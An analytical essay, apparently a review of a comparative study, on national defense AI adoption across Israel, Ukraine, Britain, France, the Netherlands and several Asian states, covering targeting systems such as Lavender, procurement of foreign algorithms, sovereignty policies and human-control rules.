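The title of Dolinko and Antebi's *Embracing the Organized Mess* (2023) refers to how Israel develops defense AI, which depends more on informal habits than on a central plan. Constant security threats keep the armed forces, arms makers and universities working on the same problems. Military service also connects the army with the technology industry, because engineers who leave for private companies can return as reservists. Borchert notes that Israel, like France, has organized some of these experts into a digital reserve.

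Borchert concludes that the informal "organized mess" produces results but leaves Israel far from making the best use of its civilian technology. Informal contacts can get a project started quickly, but they are a poor way to set common standards or keep two units from building the same thing.

Israel's established strengths are uncrewed systems, air defense and cyber warfare. According to the book's chapter on Israel, intelligence is another, and the use of AI in intelligence has contributed significantly to military successes against Hamas. Hamas still surprised Israeli intelligence on October 7, 2023. Software that sorts large amounts of data can help an army find targets without helping its leaders recognize that an attack is coming.

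The armed forces also use AI to manage their own people. It helps them identify potentially outstanding commanders early, tailor training to individuals and predict which soldiers are likely to extend their service. This is useful to an army that competes with a large technology industry for recruits. But a program that learns from past promotions may favor people who resemble earlier commanders and overlook good candidates who don't.

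Israel has since tried to make the system more orderly. Borchert had reported plans for a new technology unit in the defense ministry's research directorate. In January 2025, the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Establishes AI and Autonomy Administration* (2025) announced an administration there to centralize AI and autonomy research and development for all branches of the military. Yaron Sarig, who leads this work, later called the fighting "the first robotics war" and said that Israel had deployed tens of thousands of autonomous systems, as quoted in the ministry's *This is the First Robotics War* (2025). That number includes drone swarms and many kinds of ground robots, so it doesn't measure how many weapons choose their own targets.

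Even with a new office in place, INSS (2026), a security research institute in Tel Aviv, urged Israel in March 2026 to stop developing separate AI technologies and instead integrate AI systematically across the defense establishment.

### Choosing targets in Gaza

The most disputed Israeli uses of AI became public after the country study appeared. In November 2023 the army publicized Habsora, or "the Gospel", a system that helps analysts produce targets quickly. According to press reports, the targets it recommends are mainly buildings and other structures.

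In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a second system, Lavender, in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Six unnamed intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender used surveillance data to rate how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army approved wide use of its lists after officers checked a sample and found it right about 90 percent of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

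If the error rate in the sample applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. A 20-second review could catch few of those mistakes, because the officer would have no time to examine the evidence behind the rating.

The army rejected this account, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack, and said analysts must independently examine each target to check that it meets the requirements of international law. A speaker quoted in Ynet's *The bots struck at dawn* makes a similar point about AI in the Israeli air force, saying the system "doesn't replace humans".

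The two sides agree that a person approves each target but disagree about how much that person checks. Outsiders can't settle this without the army's records. The officers' accounts are detailed and broadly consistent, but they are anonymous and mostly concern the first months of the war.

### How war changes human control

Borchert uses Ukraine and Israel to argue that the amount of human control a state demands depends on its circumstances, and that a country under attack will accept uses of AI it would have rejected in peacetime. For Israel, Borchert quotes an army spokesman who said on October 9, 2023 that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy", and concludes that people, not the technology, lowered the threshold. The quotation is weak evidence about AI because the spokesman was describing the bombing campaign in general. The officers' accounts of Lavender, if accurate, support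 Borchert better.

Ukraine fits the argument well. Its 2020 AI strategy promised an ethical code, but work on the code had not begun when the book's chapter was written. The chapter, written after two years of war, argues that many existing principles for regulating AI were not designed for war and would hamper a country defending itself. Practice changed more slowly, and most of the Ukrainian machine-vision drones that Stepanenko described in 2025 still relied on a person to pick the target. One exception, then in battlefield trials, was a "mother drone" designed to find targets up to 300 kilometers away and strike them with two smaller drones.

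In Israel the pressure came from the speed of the system, which the officers say produced names faster than people could examine them. Jamming didn't force the army to remove people from the decision, and the army says it never did so. A rule that a human must approve every strike would therefore restrict a Ukrainian drone that has lost its radio link, but it would have changed little in the process the officers describe. Changing that process would have required a rule about how much time and evidence each approval needs.

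Russia is a poor example of a weakening norm because it was resisting binding limits on autonomous weapons years before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. A draft Russian AI law from March 2026 exempts defense entirely. The war gave Russian engineers a reason to build autonomous weapons and a place to test them.

Borchert leaves open whether changes made in wartime will last into peacetime. Ukraine is a candidate for EU membership and intends to align its digital technology laws with the EU's. Doing so would not by itself restore the earlier limits on weapons, because the EU's AI Act does not apply to military systems.

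## Britain, France, the Netherlands and Asian states

Most of the 25 states in *The Very Long Game* are neither at war nor competing to lead the world in AI, and many follow an ally's example. According to *The Very Long Game of Defense AI Adoption* (Borchert, 2024), armed forces usually take up new military ideas by imitating others, then adapt what they have borrowed, and only later develop something of their own. Most armed forces were still imitating others in defense AI in early 2024.

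### Copying American practice

Allies copy the United States mainly because they expect to fight beside it. They revise their doctrine to fit American concepts such as multi-domain operations, in which land, sea, air, space and cyber forces act together. Some also imitate Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors and weapons of every service. According to Borchert, allies also imitate the United States to show political closeness.

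Countries can copy an ally's AI offices more easily than its networks. South Korea explicitly based its plans for a National Defense AI Center on new American and British organizations, and the center opened in April 2024. The Pentagon had already folded its first AI center into a larger office by then, so allies can end up copying a design that the United States has dropped.

Taiwan's air force wanted to build a future way of fighting around AI and modeled its pilot project on the American Alpha Dogfight trials. The Taiwan chapter of *The Very Long Game* calls the attempt technically ambitious but "conceptually ill-formed" (Borchert quotes the phrase as "ill-informed"). The trials didn't settle how an air force should use software that can win a simulated dogfight. The answer for Taiwan may differ from the American one because Taiwan's pilots would probably be outnumbered, and Chinese missiles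 could hit their runways before any dogfight began.

Japan, which worries about China and North Korea, also develops defense AI in close contact with the United States. Its defense ministry published a basic policy on AI in July 2024. The fighter Japan is building with Britain and Italy may lead to joint work on AI.

### Britain's research and its small experiments

In 2022 Payne considered Britain well placed for defense AI because of its research, including the work of Google's DeepMind in London. But he expected Britain to have difficulty paying for it, because the country wanted to keep a full range of military capabilities, operate around the world and buy new technology at the same time. The British government spent roughly £1 billion a year on defense research and development and planned to spend £6.6 billion over four years, while the American defense research budget was about $130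 billion a year.

British experiments were correspondingly small. All three services were trying out drones and robots, usually a few of each. The Royal Air Force set up a squadron to test drone swarms and ran about twenty exercises with them, but it abandoned Mosquito, its first attempt at a drone to fly alongside crewed fighters.

The ministry's 2022 AI strategy divided responsibility between a policy unit and the Defence AI Centre. The centre describes its work as promoting AI, giving the services common tools and expertise, and developing projects itself. The Pentagon's first AI center had a similar mix of tasks. Britain also founded a research agency, ARIA, loosely modeled on DARPA and with a planned budget of £800 million. ARIA shares DARPA's tolerance for risky research but, unlike DARPA, has no formal link to defense.

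The ministry set up an ethics advisory committee, which gives informal advice. The ministry's policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. This can mean live supervision or setting limits before launch. With Britain's Brimstone missile, for example, people can choose in advance what type of vehicle to attack and where to search, and the missile's software then picks the individual vehicle. Payne asks what "context-appropriate" means, and thinks progress with swarms is making it harder to maintain a 2017 doctrine under which Britain had no intention of developing armed autonomous aircraft.

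The House of Commons Defence Committee was less impressed than Payne. In January 2025 it called the defense AI sector "underdeveloped" in *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*. Rozouvan and Barton report in *UK Parliament Defence Committee says country's use of AI in defence underdeveloped* that the committee found the American and Chinese governments each spend four times as much on AI as Britain does, and advised against trying to match them. The two judgments are compatible, because Payne's optimism rested on British science and the committee was looking at the companies that turn science into military products.

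Later in 2025 the army announced Asgard, a network that connects drones and other sensors to weapons and uses AI to help soldiers find targets and choose how to strike them. Troops had tried it in Estonia that May. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, the government's defense review that year treats AI as a fundamental part of modern warfare. The review also called for a similar "digital targeting web" across all the services by 2027. Asgard applies, on a smaller scale, the American idea of linking every sensor to every weapon. It is a more serious commitment than the trials Payne described, although an exercise in Estonia can't show how well the network would survive Russian jamming.

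### AI inside imported weapons

Britain gets much of its defense AI from abroad. Its Protector drone is a version of the American Reaper, and Palantir, which supplies Project Maven, also sells data analysis to Britain's Ministry of Defence. Borchert calls this "learning by procuring" and finds it even in countries with large arms industries, such as Germany, Italy and Britain. A state that buys the F-35 fighter or Israel's Arrow air-defense system also buys the software inside it.

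A government buying military AI may not know what the software does. A few test firings reveal a lot about a missile's range but less about how an algorithm will handle unfamiliar targets or jamming. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that AI can change its behavior after delivery and that its usefulness depends on who holds the rights to the data and models. Buyers also need specialists to tell whether the product works. Britain designed its procurement system for ships, tanks and aircraft, and recent reforms have made buying faster without necessarily solving these problems.

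The Dutch have run into the same difficulty. The Netherlands was the second foreign partner to receive the F-35, but owning the aircraft evidently didn't teach its ministry enough about the use of AI in modern weapons. *Leveraging Data Science for Defence in the Digital Age* (Heineken-van Dooren and Lindelauf, 2024) reports that the ministry is working with the supplier to learn more. The ministry now considers access to data when it buys new systems, which gives it some leverage before it signs the contract.

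Imported software can also displace domestic products and become deeply embedded in a country's defenses. In May 2023 the head of Israel's missile defense organization said that Israel would integrate its algorithms "inside the Finnish command and control". Borchert asks how far a country should let foreign algorithms into its own systems and how much say it would have in adjusting them. If six missiles are approaching and a battery has four interceptors, software that recommends which missiles to stop is also recommending what to protect. Finland would want to decide for itself whether, for example, an air base comes before a power station.

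The Observatory's later studies cover states that are less able to build their own systems. New Zealand, the subject of Steff's 2026 study, has fewer than 10,000 regular troops and flies American P-8A patrol aircraft. A force that small can hardly write its own software for every system, so its main choice is whose software to trust. Indonesia, which Ario Bimo and Jatmiko covered in 2025, has a much larger force and buys from several countries, with French fighters on order and drones from China and Turkey. This makes Indonesia less dependent on any one country, but it also makes it harder to combine the different systems' software in one network.

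### France's wish for sovereign AI

France wants to control the AI its forces use. Its 2019 defense AI strategy set out to build a national base of laboratories, arms makers and start-ups, and the defense ministry aimed to spend about €100 million a year. The French chapter of *The Very Long Game* describes many projects but little large-scale use, partly because the ministry is reluctant to share its data.

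The most ambitious project, ARTEMIS.IA, received almost a third of the money. The ministry started it in 2017 to process the mass of data from satellites and other sensors on a French platform. Other companies would then supply applications for that platform. Three suppliers began in parallel, and the ministry meant to keep them competing until it could identify the best proposal. Its rules banned joint contracts and allowed only one supplier to continue after the second phase.

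The suppliers got around the rules. Two of them, Thales and Atos, formed a joint venture called Athea, and in 2019 the government chose a system that merged their proposals. Companies that lost a round could come back as subcontractors, so losing did them little harm, and the ministry never got a clear choice between rival designs. The ministry opened the program to start-ups only in 2022, with €13 million for adding their software.

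ARTEMIS.IA also lacked data, which more competition among suppliers wouldn't have fixed. A separate digital directorate was in charge of the ministry's data, and when the chapter was written the platform still wasn't connected to sources such as France's military observation satellites.

A smaller project went better. In 2020 the military intelligence directorate worked with the start-up Preligens on software that detects activity at important sites in satellite images. Preligens trained its models on commercial images, then installed the software on the directorate's premises without an internet connection. The analysts could explain only part of their work because they were sworn to secrecy, but the software still freed them from counting objects by hand.

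France's separate budgets for research and equipment then slowed the project. The split suits warships, because engineers finish most of the design before the yard starts building. But developers keep changing software after people have begun using it, so the same work belongs to both budgets. The ministry and Preligens needed many months of negotiation to move from the trial to operational use. The United States has a similar gap between research and procurement.

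France has since reorganized its work on defense AI. The coordination unit it created in 2019 brought specialists together but had no authority over data. A new ministerial agency, AMIAD, took over the leading role on May 1, 2024. According to AASSDN, an association of French intelligence veterans, AMIAD planned to recruit 300 people by the end of 2026, and the ministry has identified 400 possible uses for AI. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* describes a three-year agreement, led by AMIAD, that gives the forces access to language models from the French company Mistral. The forces can run the models on their own computers and so keep control of their data. AMIAD is also involved in Pendragon, a project to develop command software for an all-robot unit, according to Theatrum Belli, a French military website.

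On June 19, 2026, the government went further and designated defense AI an "essential security interest", to be under full national control from design to deployment, according to a ministry statement reproduced in AASSDN's *La France désigne l’intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026). EU treaties let members depart from common market rules to protect such interests, so the decision could make it easier to reserve contracts for French companies. That would help Mistral, but competition among only French companies can be weak, as it was for ARTEMIS.IA.

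RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, notes that France can't match the spending of the AI superpowers but has an advantage in its arms industry. France builds its own Rafale fighter and can decide which algorithms go into it. It is still far from its goal of full control, since the French AI company Mistral depends on American processors.

### Dutch algorithms and the ELSA Lab

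The Netherlands, which flies the F-35, has a narrower idea of sovereignty. Borchert reports that it has entrusted TNO, a public research organization, with the algorithms most closely tied to how its forces plan and carry out certain operations, and has kept industry out of that work. The Netherlands AI Coalition, a partnership of government, companies and universities, says such work "cannot be left to just anyone" and that knowledge of how the systems work must stay in the country. There is also a military reason, since an enemy who knew how Dutch planning software weighs speed against risk could guess the plans it would recommend.

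The restriction doesn't cover everything the Dutch defense ministry uses. The ministry joins civilian projects in fields such as logistics and health care, where secrecy matters less. The Dutch approach costs less than the French one because the state has to protect only a small part of its AI, but it relies heavily on a few public institutes. On November 20, 2026, NLR's *Balanced use of artificial intelligence* listed a new agreement under which the defense ministry, TNO and the national aerospace and maritime institutes will work together more closely.

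Heineken-van Dooren and Lindelauf present the Netherlands as a leader in responsible military AI. Lindelauf holds a chair at the Dutch defense academy, and their chapter relies heavily on official plans, but it describes some practical work. At the ELSA Lab Defence, named for the ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI, universities and defense organizations work together on questions such as whether a commander should prefer a complex model that is more accurate or a simpler one that people can understand. The researchers study such choices in realistic cases, including terrain analysis for helicopter missions. They also ask the public and defense staff what uses they would accept.

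The army has gone beyond studies and sent an infantry platoon with armed ground robots to Lithuania for further experiments. Like the drones in Ukraine, the robots need some autonomy in case of jamming, but army policy requires meaningful human control. The ELSA Lab can help define that control, but the army will have to test in exercises whether people can keep it when the robots lose their signal.

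### Digital societies and their armed forces

Borchert was surprised to find that highly digital societies do not necessarily have armed forces that use AI well. Estonia, for example, is known for its online public services, but its conservative military concentrates on more immediate needs.

In Taiwan, commercial technology companies and arms makers have little to do with each other. The armed forces therefore have poor access to the engineers behind one of the world's most advanced electronics industries. The Taiwan chapter of *The Very Long Game* finds plenty of good ideas at lower levels but describes existing programs as piecemeal and mostly aimed at doing familiar work faster and more cheaply. In July 2026, experts cited by War on the Rocks (2026), an American defense website, still found no common framework or technical standards for military AI. Each service could end up paying for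 its own incompatible system. Competition among the services might eventually produce a better standard, but Taiwan may not have time to wait.

South Korea, covered in *Will the one ring hold?* (Park, 2024), has a more urgent reason to automate. Its forces shrank by about a fifth in six years, to roughly 450,000 in 2025, because fewer young men are reaching military age. Borchert thinks this could push the country from assisting soldiers with AI toward replacing them with it. South Korea was the only one of the 25 states in which civilian ministries, mainly the science ministry, helped pay for defense AI. It had also gone furthest in giving each service its own units for experiments. But civilian companies find the defense industry unattractive to work with, and coordination between ministries does little to change that.

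A smaller army makes automation attractive to South Korea, but Choi warns in *South Korean Military-AI Integration* that AI could misread an adversary's behavior and that faster decisions would leave less time to calm a crisis. North Korea is close enough that a false alarm could be very dangerous.

India's problem is keeping and using its talent. In *Passive Ambitions, Active Limitations*, Mohan (2024) argues that the country has many skilled AI workers but produces comparatively few patents and new ideas. Mohan leaves open whether the schools and job market explain this or India needs more time. After a task force reported in 2018, the government created a Defence AI Council and a Defence AI Projects Agency. In 2022 it presented about 75 military AI products, and the army has installed some 140 AI-based surveillance systems along the borders with Pakistan and China. There is little public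 evidence of how well any of them work.

The new bodies haven't given India a central authority for defense AI, and by Mohan's figures the dedicated AI fund is less than 0.2% of the defense budget. India also opened five research laboratories where everyone, including the director, must be under 35, but they have struggled to find staff because private companies pay much more. Ray (2026), in *India's AI playbook*, describes a heavy loss of talent from the wider economy to richer countries, despite recent measures to attract people back. Vikramaditya (2026), writing for an Indian maritime research institute, sees the main gap as the networks, data standards and institutions that would let the forces' separate systems work together, and hiring more engineers would not supply these.

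Singapore may be the best test of Borchert's finding, because it has done more than add an AI office. In 2022 it created the Digital and Intelligence Service as a fourth branch of its armed forces. A center within the service now coordinates work on AI, and specialists can make a career there without first becoming pilots or infantry officers. In March 2025 the government announced two more commands within the branch, one for cyber defense and one for digital systems. Singapore's small population limits how many soldiers it can recruit, which gives it a strong reason to make this work. Singapore was also early to publish guiding principles for defense AI, in 2019 according to Borchert, and it uses them in its defense diplomacy.
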